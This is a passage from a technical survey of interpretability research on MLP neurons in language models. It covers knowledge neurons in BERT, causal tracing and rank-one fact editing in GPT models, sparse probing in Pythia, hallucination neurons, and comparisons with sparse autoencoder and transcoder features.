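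One author also judged 50 features of each kind from Gemma-2-2B without knowing their source. The annotator found a clear pattern in only 14 neurons and 15 SAE features, so the two methods were about equally interpretable, but most features of both kinds showed no clear pattern. A transcoder, which is a sparse network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, did better, with 27 out of 50. Most of its advantage came from simple features, such as those for particular words.

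*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, first published in 2024, conflicts with the findings of Ye and colleagues. It reports that 100 random SAE features were significantly more interpretable than 100 random neurons, which typically responded to several unrelated contexts. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. These SAEs read the residual stream, so they could find features that no single MLP computes, which may partly explain the conflict.

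*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* recommends neurons as a standard baseline for new methods, as do Ye and colleagues, who also found that neurons and transcoders mostly yield different features. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, only 5.7% of neurons matched a transcoder feature with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The transcoder may have split neurons into simpler parts or learned features that the MLP doesn't have.

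Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used a looser threshold of 0.7 but required both the input and output weights to match. Across 13 public transcoders, features that matched a single neuron made up a substantial share of the active features in late layers. They were the only features that corresponded reliably to something in the MLP, while the others varied more between training runs. The unmatched features are therefore weaker evidence about what the MLP computes, even when they are easy to interpret.

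## Knowledge neurons, from BERT to decoder-only models

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) made the best-known claim about BERT's MLP neurons, that a handful of them express a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. The paper measured MLP neurons, unlike the BERT studies of hidden-state dimensions. Researchers still use its method on large language models. For example, *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses it to find neurons related to social bias.

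### Finding the neurons for a fact

Dai and colleagues gave BERT-base fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", with BERT's mask token in the blank. They then estimated how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the right answer, measuring neurons only at the masked position, where BERT makes its prediction.

Let P(w) be the probability of the right answer when the researchers fix one neuron's activation at w, and let w̄ be its normal activation. The neuron's score is

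Attr = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where P′ is the slope of P. This technique, called integrated gradients, adds up the slope along the whole path from zero to the normal activation, because the slope at a single point can mislead. Suppose P rises from 0.2 to 0.5 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat up to the normal value of 2. The slope at 2 is zero, although the neuron has raised the probability by 0.3. The integral gives 0.3. In practice, the researchers averaged the slope over 20 evenly spaced points.

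Since only one neuron varies in this formula, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability when we set that neuron to zero. The score therefore estimates the effect of ablating the neuron.

A neuron can also score highly because it responds to the wording or grammar of a prompt. To remove such neurons, Dai and colleagues used several paraphrases of each fact, taken from a dataset with 27,738 facts, 34 relations and an average of 8.63 prompt templates per relation. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the maximum. They then kept only the neurons shared by more than 70% of a fact's prompts, and adjusted this threshold for each relation until an average of two to five neurons per fact remained.

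The researchers ended up with an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Their procedure guarantees a number in that range, so this average is not evidence that BERT concentrates a fact in so few neurons. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. When the researchers chose neurons by activation alone, the overlaps were 2.85 and 1.92. Most of the knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers.

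### Suppressing, amplifying and editing

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. The same interventions on neurons chosen by activation changed it by only −1.47% and −1.27%. These are relative changes, so if the probability of "Dublin" was 0.60, suppression would lower it to about 0.43, and "Dublin" could easily remain the top answer.

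The suppression result is also partly circular, since the method selects neurons whose removal should lower the probability. Doubling the activations is a better test because the score doesn't use activations above the normal value. The best evidence comes from new text that Dai and colleagues collected from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on pages that mentioned both parts of a fact, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on pages that mentioned only the first part, with a random word masked. The neurons for Ireland's capital were much more active on sentences that called Dublin the capital than on sentences that only mentioned Dublin and Ireland together.

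The researchers also tried to change facts by editing the output vectors of these neurons. If t is the embedding of the old answer and t′ that of the new one, the edit is

v_i → v_i − t + 8t′

This made the new answer BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, while the same edit to random neurons never succeeded. In another test, they zeroed the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often for facts about birthplaces. BERT's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, roughly doubled on birthplaces and rose by 1.1% on other relations.

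### Causal tracing in GPT models

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in decoder-only models with a different method, causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which the right answer is "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the researchers record all internal activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
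3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at a chosen token and layer.

The effect of that activation is

P(answer, with noise and one activation restored) − P(answer, with noise)

In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

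This seems to conflict with Dai and colleagues' finding that BERT's knowledge neurons are in its top layers. But BERT may also have a step at the subject's name, which their method couldn't have detected because it measured neurons only at the masked position.

### Rank-one editing

To test their account, Meng and colleagues wrote false facts into a single MLP layer, a method they call Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Let k be the list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, averaged over several short texts that end with it. A search finds an MLP output v that would make the model give the new answer. The edit then changes the output matrix to

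W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C describes which activations usually occur together on Wikipedia text, and it helps keep the edit from disturbing other facts. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the layer now produces the desired output for this subject.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. The true answer was more probable for 75.4% of similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before the edit. They also tried Dai's edit, which increased the share of prompts where the false answer was more probable only from 22.2% to 28.7%.

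ROME can change the output vector of every neuron in the layer, each in proportion to its entry in C⁻¹k, rather than editing only a few knowledge neurons. Meng and colleagues treat the whole matrix as the memory and contrast this with the view that each neuron is a separate memory. Their results therefore support the idea that MLPs in a decoder help to recall facts, but not the idea that about four neurons express each fact.

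### Tracing doesn't predict where an edit works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing effects barely predict edit success in GPT-J, a decoder with 6 billion parameters. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, one would expect edits to work best there. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and compared the tracing effect with the success of a rank-one edit for each fact and layer. The correlation was −0.13 in layer 6, the default choice for GPT-J, and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

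Edits succeeded almost everywhere, with an average score above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. However, results were similar with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident in it. Across all of these, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers in others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still think causal tracing shows where the model's activations carry a fact. But if edits work in many layers, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact beforehand. This also weakens the case for knowledge neurons in BERT, since Dai and colleagues used interventions to confirm that they had found the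 right neurons.

### BERT neurons for singular and plural

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai's method to grammar. They took 1,000 sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", masked the determiner ("those"), and searched for neurons that raise the probability of the correct determiner. To vary the context, they inserted each of 283 determiner-noun pairs into all 1,000 sentences.

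The search identified one neuron in BERT's tenth layer for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It identified another, in the eleventh layer, for most singular combinations and no plural ones. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including "two", "both" and "several", which weren't used in the search. It also made most singular words more likely. Suppressing the singular neuron had a weaker effect in the opposite direction.

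The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which often comes before a plural noun but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

Suppression shifted probabilities but seldom changed which determiner BERT preferred. On four versions of the test, BERT chose the right determiner in 97.1–100% of cases before suppression and 94.4–96.9% after. The largest drop was 5.2 points. Niu and colleagues also cite Yao and colleagues, who found that Dai's method of editing facts succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The lowest figure was for GPT-J.

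They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge, which depends partly on what counts as knowledge. Their empirical argument is stronger, because the same search finds neurons for grammar and for facts, in the same upper layers and with similarly modest effects, so it doesn't identify anything specific to facts. The small number of changed answers is less convincing evidence, because a drop of 5 points is a lot for one or two neurons out of 36,864, and the rest of the model may compensate for their loss.

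### The same search in GPT-2 and Llama 2

Niu and colleagues repeated the search on the base version of GPT-2 and on Llama 2 7B. They couldn't use the determiner test, because in "those horses" the noun comes after the word the model has to predict. Instead, they used tests in which the noun or verb comes last.

They measured how consistent the neuron scores were in two ways. One is the threshold that left two to five neurons, meaning the share of prompts that had to have a neuron in common. For the other, they scaled each prompt's list of scores to length 1, stacked the n lists into a matrix with largest singular value σ, and computed

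R² = (σ² − 1) / (n − 1)

This is 1 if all prompts have the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. The table shows averages over 34 kinds of fact and over the four determiner-noun agreement tests that could be run on all three models.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: threshold | 72% | 78% | 61% |
| Facts: R² | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Noun agreement: threshold | 75% | 54% | 45% |
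| Noun agreement: R² | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

For facts, the scores were about as consistent in GPT-2 as in BERT and somewhat less so in Llama 2. For noun agreement, they were much less consistent in both decoders, so neither has a clear counterpart to BERT's pair of number neurons. This is probably because the decoders in these tests had to predict one of hundreds of possible nouns from only the text before it, whereas BERT could also use the rest of the sentence.

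Subject-verb agreement looked more like the BERT result. In Llama 2, the search found the same single last-layer neuron for singular verbs in all four tests. In GPT-2, suppressing the neurons for singular verbs made those verbs less likely and hardly affected plural ones, and suppressing the plural neurons had an even clearer effect. The effects were weaker in Llama 2. Niu and colleagues attribute this to its size, since each neuron matters less in a larger model. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in architecture and training data.

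### Reversed facts and synonyms

Niu and colleagues then tested rank-one edits in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. The edits worked on 96–100% of the prompts used to make them, but often failed to change related statements that should have changed too. For example, after an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL gave Rome as the capital of Canada but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

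The measurements covered 937 edits about capitals and 568 about people's fields of work. After an edit that changed a philosopher's field to linguistics, for instance, the model should have assigned a higher probability to "linguist" than to "philosopher" as a description of that person. In both models, success was much lower on reversed facts and on synonyms than on the original prompts.

The failures on reversed facts are less damaging than the failures on synonyms. Meng and colleagues had already written that their edits work in one direction, and a model may well store the two directions separately. The formula for the edit helps to explain the failures on synonyms. For a subject with activations k₂, the edit changes the layer's output by Λ · (C⁻¹k)ᵀk₂. If "tooth pain" activates different neurons from "toothache", this product is close to zero, so the edit changes the answer for one name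 of the subject but has almost no effect for the other.

Niu and colleagues also applied causal tracing to grammar in GPT-2 XL. The division between an early MLP step and a late attention step was much less clear than for facts. For subject-verb agreement, the order was reversed, with attention effects strongest around layer 25 and MLP effects strongest in layers 30–35.

### Editing neurons in Llama

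The clearest test of Dai's method on newer decoders comes from Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*. They compared it with rank-one editing and with their own way of choosing neurons. For an answer token t, they score each neuron by

a_i · (u_t · v_i)

where u_t is the vector that the model's final matrix uses to score t. A neuron therefore scores highly if it is active and its output vector directly promotes the answer. Their method selects about 20 neurons per fact and searches for the best vector to add to each neuron's output vector. The table shows how often each model gave the new answer. In the last row, the researchers used their own editing procedure but chose the neurons at random.

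| Method | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.5% | 27.0% | 23.1% |
| Dai's method | 18.1% | 21.3% | 17.1% |
| Rank-one editing | 99.2% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Pan's method | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Pan's method, random neurons | 85.6% | 98.9% | 100.0% |

Dai's method did worse than no edit at all. Much of the problem is probably its fixed rule of subtracting one word embedding and adding another. When the researchers optimized the change instead, editing random neurons was enough for a perfect score in Llama 3, so the poor result doesn't show that Dai's method selects the wrong neurons.

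Edits did generalize better with selected neurons than with random ones. When Pan and colleagues referred to the subject by another name, Llama 3 gave the new answer 89.6% of the time with selected neurons and 79.0% with random ones. In GPT-J, the rates were 90.6% and 60.8%. This comparison, unlike the near-perfect success rates, is some evidence that the selected neurons are connected to the fact.

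*Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) also used gradients to choose where to edit, and found that edits in the MLP succeeded more often than edits in attention. The MLP's output matrix was the best place to edit overall. Given the results of Hase and colleagues, this is better evidence about where to edit than about where the model stores facts.

### Ablating neurons in other decoders

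In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a newer method to find knowledge neurons in two Gemma 2 models. Zeroing the neurons for a fact lowered the probability of the right answer by roughly 45%, compared with 29% in BERT. But a fact in Gemma 2 could involve 20 or more neurons, so each one may well have mattered less.

Removing SAE features of the residual stream after the MLP lowered the probability by about 85%. Removing one such feature had about three times the effect of removing one neuron. This comparison favors the SAE, because the residual stream also contains the output of all earlier layers. Chen and colleagues also found that knowledge neurons were active on unrelated facts, while SAE features mostly weren't.

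The original search gave a very different result in GPT-2 Small than in BERT. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied it to the last layer on 20 prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. Eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Many of these recurring neurons promote common words such as "the" and "and", or suppress wrong candidates. Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average.

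Balogh concludes that these neurons direct the prediction in general and don't store facts. The same neurons recur across facts, which is good evidence against fact-specific neurons in that layer. In BERT, facts with different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons. The rise in probability is harder to interpret. By Dai's formula, zeroing a neuron with a positive score should lower the probability, so the rise must come from interactions among the 20 neurons or from differences in how Balogh computed or ranked the scores. The experiment is small and covers only one layer. Balogh notes that MLPs in middle layers may still promote the right answer.

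Neurons in Llama may be specific more to a relation than to a single fact. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons that respond to one of 12 relations in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Switching off more of a relation's neurons made the model fail on more of that relation's facts, so the facts did not all depend on the same small set of neurons. Some neurons served several relations, and switching off one relation's neurons sometimes improved performance on another. These findings partly fit the BERT result that facts with the same relation shared more neurons than facts with different relations.

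Dai and colleagues left multilingual models for future work. If a neuron expresses a fact and not its wording, it should respond to the same fact in any language. In *Sharing Matters* (2024), Wang, Haddow and colleagues gave decoders the same prompts in ten languages and recorded which neurons had positive activations at the last token. In BLOOMZ-7B, fewer neurons were active in all ten languages for factual prompts than for the other tasks, and more were active in only one or some of the languages. Almost no neuron was consistently shared, or consistently specific to one language, across all the facts. However, a neuron can have a positive activation without contributing to the answer, so this is only indirect evidence about knowledge neurons.

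### What carried over from BERT

Dai's method carried over best. Researchers can compute its scores in any decoder as long as the answer comes at the end of the prompt, and for facts the scores were nearly as consistent across paraphrases in GPT-2 and Llama 2 as in BERT. But the method always returns a few neurons, whatever the model, so getting some from Llama is little evidence that Llama has knowledge neurons.

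The concentration in upper layers carried over only in part. Most of the grammar neurons that Niu and colleagues list for Llama 2 are in the last two of its 32 layers, and Pan and colleagues also found their neurons mainly in higher layers. In GPT-2, however, 11 of the 14 neurons for singular nouns in the simplest agreement test were in the first layer. The searches that found neurons mainly in upper layers examined only the position where the model gives its answer, and Pan's score measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output, which probably favors late layers. The finding of a middle-layer step at the subject's name came from work on GPT models, not BERT.

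Post-training doesn't seem to move this step much. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) swapped activations between true and false statements that differ only in their subject, such as the city in "The city of Seattle is in France". It found that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B carry such facts in nearly identical places. A location found in a base model therefore probably holds for its chat version, though these two differ much less than BERT and Llama do.

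The size of the effect in BERT did not carry over to decoder-only models. Suppressing a fact's neurons lowered the answer's probability by 29% in BERT and by roughly 45% in Gemma 2, though the Gemma 2 experiment used more neurons and a different search method. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, suppression raised the probability. For grammar, the effect was weaker in Llama 2 than in GPT-2. Dai's editing method, which changed about a third of the facts tested in BERT, failed in GPT-J, Llama 2 and Llama 3.

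## Sparse probing of MLP neurons in Pythia

Sparse probing is a search for the few neurons whose activations best predict a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. It differs from Dai's search for knowledge neurons, which starts from an answer and targets neurons that make it more likely. Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probing to decoder-only models on a large scale in 2023, and later researchers have reused the method and some of the tasks.

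The researchers studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All seven were trained on the same text in the same order, which makes it easier to compare sizes. The smallest has 12,288 MLP neurons and the largest 524,288. They probed for over 100 yes-or-no features in ten groups: natural languages, programming languages, document sources, parts of speech, grammatical relations, morphology, simple text features such as capital letters, compound words, LaTeX markup, and facts about people.

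For each feature and layer, they trained linear probes on the activations of at most k neurons, with k falling from 256 to 1, and tested them on held-out text. The probes used activations at a single token for features of individual tokens, and each neuron's average activation over the passage for features of whole passages. An average doesn't show whether a neuron is active on all French words or only on French nouns, so they also checked individual tokens for the neurons they examined closely.

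### Choosing the neurons

A layer of the smallest model has 2,048 neurons, from which one can choose about 1.4 billion different sets of three. Trying them all is impractical, so researchers need a shortcut. The simplest is to score each neuron j by

s_j = (average activation with the feature) − (average activation without it)

and keep the k neurons with the largest differences. To go from 256 neurons down to one, Gurnee and colleagues instead trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, retrained on those, and repeated. They also tried an algorithm that can prove it has found the best set. The table shows average scores in the best layer, where 1 is perfect.

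| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in averages | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest weights in a probe with an absolute-value penalty | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Search for the provably best set | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The last method partly answers Antverg and Belinkov's objection that a low score may be due to a bad ranking of the neurons. But it considered only the 50 neurons with the largest differences, and for larger k it often ran out of time before proving anything. The choice of method made little difference to the scores. The random baseline is more important, because eight arbitrary neurons reached 0.755, so a score of 0.85 with eight selected neurons is a gain of only 0.095.

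### Neurons broader or narrower than the label

The scores in the table are F1 scores, which combine two measures:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If a neuron is active on all 100 passive verbs in a sample and on 100 other words, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.5, and its F1 score is 0.67. High recall with low precision suggests the neuron's feature is broader than the label, and the reverse suggests it is narrower. In Pythia 6.9B, one neuron was active on every passive verb but also on neighboring prepositions and some other participles. Another was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones.

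Low precision can also mean that a neuron is polysemantic, but precision depends on the negative examples in the dataset. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet less than half of its activations were on paper titles, and most of the rest were on section titles. As an illustration, suppose a paper has 10 tokens in its title, 20 in section titles and 10,000 elsewhere. If a neuron is active on both kinds of title, only a third of its activations are on the paper's title. But a dataset with 1,000 paper title tokens and 1,000 random other tokens would contain only about two from section titles, so the neuron's precision would be 0.998.

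### Compound words in early layers

Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 compound words, including "social security" and "prime factors". For each, they collected 2,000 snippets that ended with the compound and 8,000 that ended with a word pair sharing only its first word or only its second. Many single neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly.

On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 texts that activated it most contained German words starting with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 texts would wrongly conclude that the neuron was specific to such words, the same interpretability illusion as in BERT.

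Adding up the activations of several of these neurons solves the problem. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that responded to "social security", but each also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 2 on "social security", 4 on a different unrelated phrase, and 0 on the other neurons' phrases. No single neuron can identify "social security", but the sum is 6 for "social security" and only 4 for each of the other phrases.

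Two-word phrases are well suited to this kind of sharing because only one can end at a given token. The model never has to represent "social security" and "prime factors" at the same position, so the two can't interfere with each other there.

The weights provide a second piece of evidence. Suppose a model stores n such phrases in two dimensions, as n directions of length α spaced evenly around a circle, and uses one ReLU neuron to detect each. The neuron should output 1 for its own phrase and 0 for the nearest neighbor:

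α² + b = 1

α² · cos(2π/n) + b = 0

This gives α² = 1.45 and a bias b of −0.45 for n = 5, and α² = 22.5 and b = −21.5 for n = 21. Packing in more phrases therefore takes larger input weights and more negative biases, a combination Gurnee and colleagues found mainly in the first quarter of the layers. This is only suggestive, as they acknowledge, because the calculation gives each phrase its own neuron and other things could make the weights large.

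The sums are good evidence that small groups of polysemantic neurons jointly represent a phrase. Superposition also requires that there be more features than neurons. An experiment with 21 compounds can't establish that, though Gurnee and colleagues consider it obvious given how many phrases and names a model can recognize.

### Context neurons in middle layers

Some features, mostly properties of a whole passage, seemed to have their own neuron, mainly in the middle layers. The researchers found neurons for French text, code in the programming language Go, and US patent documents. The Go neuron, in layer 6 of Pythia 1B, was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use it. Such a neuron could help the model distinguish between the meanings of an ambiguous token.

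Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons seemingly monosemantic, and stress how hard monosemanticity would be to prove. The French neuron was also active on French names in other languages, and many code neurons were inactive on comments within code. A neuron could also respond to something so rare that no sample of ordinary text would reveal it. All the language samples came from the European Parliament, so a probe might have picked up a topic or style more common in one language.

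The researchers then set single neurons to zero and measured the change in the model's loss. In the smallest model, removing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, removing one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The two figures may describe different features, because the neurons they show for the largest model detect a document's source rather than its language.

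The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons. Two measurements can't establish a trend, but this is roughly what one would expect if larger models spread the same work over more neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, almost as many as the largest Pythia model. A neuron that detects French in Llama may be as accurate as the one in the smallest Pythia model and still have very little effect by itself. Claims that one neuron controls a behavior in a model this size therefore need direct causal evidence, and a tiny ablation effect doesn't show that the neuron fails to detect the feature.

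### Accurate neurons that the model hardly uses

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) followed neurons that respond to German text through the training of the smallest Pythia model. They found 229 neurons that distinguished German from English with an F1 score above 0.85 at some point in training. Most had no noticeable effect on the loss when the researchers replaced their activations with a typical value for English. This may be partly because many of them were accurate only briefly, early in training.

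A neuron in layer 3 is more informative because it stayed accurate. It detected German with an F1 score of 0.9 by checkpoint 13, but removing it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%. At checkpoint 100, removing it raised the loss by over 10%, so the neuron could detect German long before the rest of the model relied on it.

To find out how the model used the German neuron, Quirke and colleagues removed it while holding all later layers at their normal activations. This isolated the neuron's direct effect on the output, which was mainly to make common German tokens more likely. The neuron also had a large indirect effect, which this test could not measure. Some neurons in later layers continue common German three-token sequences, but only when the German neuron is active.

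Ablation may also fail to test whether a model needs a feature, because it can leave the feature's information in place. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that removing the direction a probe uses does not remove the information the probe read, and recommends training a new probe on the ablated activations. If a new probe could still detect the context in Pythia 6.9B without the ablated neuron, the 0.2% would reflect the effect of one neuron and would be very weak evidence of how much the model depends on the feature.

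### Sparsity and model size

On average, larger Pythia models represented a feature with fewer neurons, but this varied by type of feature. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as model size increased, while those of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some of the simplest text features, the smallest models had the most concentrated representations.

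Gurnee and colleagues suggest that two opposing processes occur as models grow. A larger model can dedicate a neuron to a feature that a smaller one lacks the capacity to represent separately. It can also split a feature across several more specific neurons. For example, a small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and emphatic online comments. A single-neuron probe for capitals would then do worse on the larger model, even though that model makes finer distinctions.

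Splitting also makes probing results harder to interpret. When one neuron predicts a feature badly and several predict it well, the result looks like superposition, even though the label may simply cover several features. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different sports, so a probe for athletes needs several of them. This case is recognizable because only one of those neurons is active for a given athlete. A label that combines features is harder to recognize. A probe for living female soccer players might need three neurons, for being alive, being female and playing soccer, and all three would be active together, as they would be in superposition.

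Some features were not sparse. A probe needed about 1,024 neurons to distinguish true statements from false ones with 90% accuracy. Single neurons could predict a person's gender or occupation, but removing them had very little effect on the model's ability to answer questions about these facts.

The method also has limitations. Each probe reads one layer, so it can't find a feature that the model builds up over several layers. If two neurons carry the same information, a sparse probe may select only one of them. Gurnee and colleagues studied only yes-or-no features in one family of models, and they don't rule out that larger models work differently.

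### Hallucination neurons in newer models

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used sparse probes to predict hallucinations (plausible but false answers) in six Mistral, Gemma and Llama models. They measured each neuron by the length of the vector it adds relative to the length of its layer's output. They then trained a probe on answers to trivia questions, with a penalty on the absolute values of the probe's weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe selected about 0.002% of the neurons, or roughly nine.

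These neurons predicted hallucinations on trivia questions with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for the same number of random neurons. In Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 82.7% and 68.4%. On questions about things that don't exist, the selected neurons reached 96.7% in the 70B model but only 43.1% in the 8B model, where random neurons did better, at 50.6%.

When Gao and colleagues scaled the selected neurons' activations up or down, the three larger models changed their behavior less than the three smaller ones, with an average slope of 2.40 compared with 3.03. The difference is in the same direction as in Pythia but far smaller. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Gao and colleagues scaled groups of neurons and measured compliance with bad requests and false claims.

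In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with stricter labels in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection worked again, especially on biomedical questions, but the choice of neurons was fairly arbitrary. Across three datasets, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma correlated above 0.7 with a neuron that the probe had left out. When they resampled the training data, the share of neurons common to two selections averaged 0.45 to 0.69. When they used a squared penalty instead, only 0–25% of the selected neurons still ranked at the top. This problem led Durrani and colleagues to combine the two penalties in their work on BERT.

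The causal evidence is also weaker than Cavus and colleagues suggest. Switching off nine neurons significantly lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia questions, from 49.6% to 47.2%. But switching off random neurons from the same layers also lowered it, to 48.2%, and the significance test compared the intervention only with the unmodified model. The evidence that a few neurons can predict hallucinations is therefore much better than the evidence that those neurons cause them.

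### Neurons compared with SAE and transcoder features

If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) separate features that neurons mix together, probes on SAE features should do better than ordinary probes on the full activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 datasets, using the residual streams of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tests included settings with little training data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. Adding SAE probes to the methods a researcher could choose from did not consistently improve results.

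An apparently clear feature can be narrower than its description. One SAE feature for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. On text translated into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski) used the same 113 tasks to compare MLP neurons with transcoders, which are sparse imitations of an MLP. It counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as two features, since gated neurons can activate with either sign. Each score is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

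| Model | Neurons, k = 1 | Transcoder, k = 1 | Neurons, k = 16 | Transcoder, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 |

Neurons did better in every model tested. Both methods' scores are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer did best on the test data. High scores also don't require learned features, since Ye and colleagues found that sparse probes did almost as well on models with random weights.

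Single transcoder features did better than single neurons on compound words. Shabalin and Piotrowski built 1,500 tests like those used on Pythia and ran them on the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. In the first layer, the best neuron scored 0.891 on average and the best transcoder feature scored 0.988. Using eight neurons raised the score to 0.991, which is consistent with the Pythia finding that several neurons represent a phrase together.

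Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked at the text that most activated each selected unit. It contained the right phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% and 0.6%, and the figure for another transcoder with similar probe scores was only 2.6%. A sparse probe can therefore be very accurate even when its neuron responds mainly to something other than the phrase. The figure for neurons was higher, at 20.1%, in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs and so has far more neurons to choose from.

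## Single neurons in Llama

Sparse probes select neurons by when they are active. In Llama, this leaves out whether a strongly active neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream or subtracts it. Some recent work on Llama therefore examines neurons' outputs as well as what activates them.

### The gate and the sign

A neuron in Llama has two lists of input weights, w_gate and w_up. It computes one value from each and combines them:

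g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

The neuron then adds a · v to the stream, where v is its output vector. The table shows how the two signs interact.

| Gate value g | Up value u | SiLU(g) | Activation a | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.93 | 11.8 | Adds v strongly |
| 4 | −3 | 3.93 | −11.8 | Subtracts v strongly |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.8 | Subtracts v weakly |
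| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.8 | Adds v weakly |
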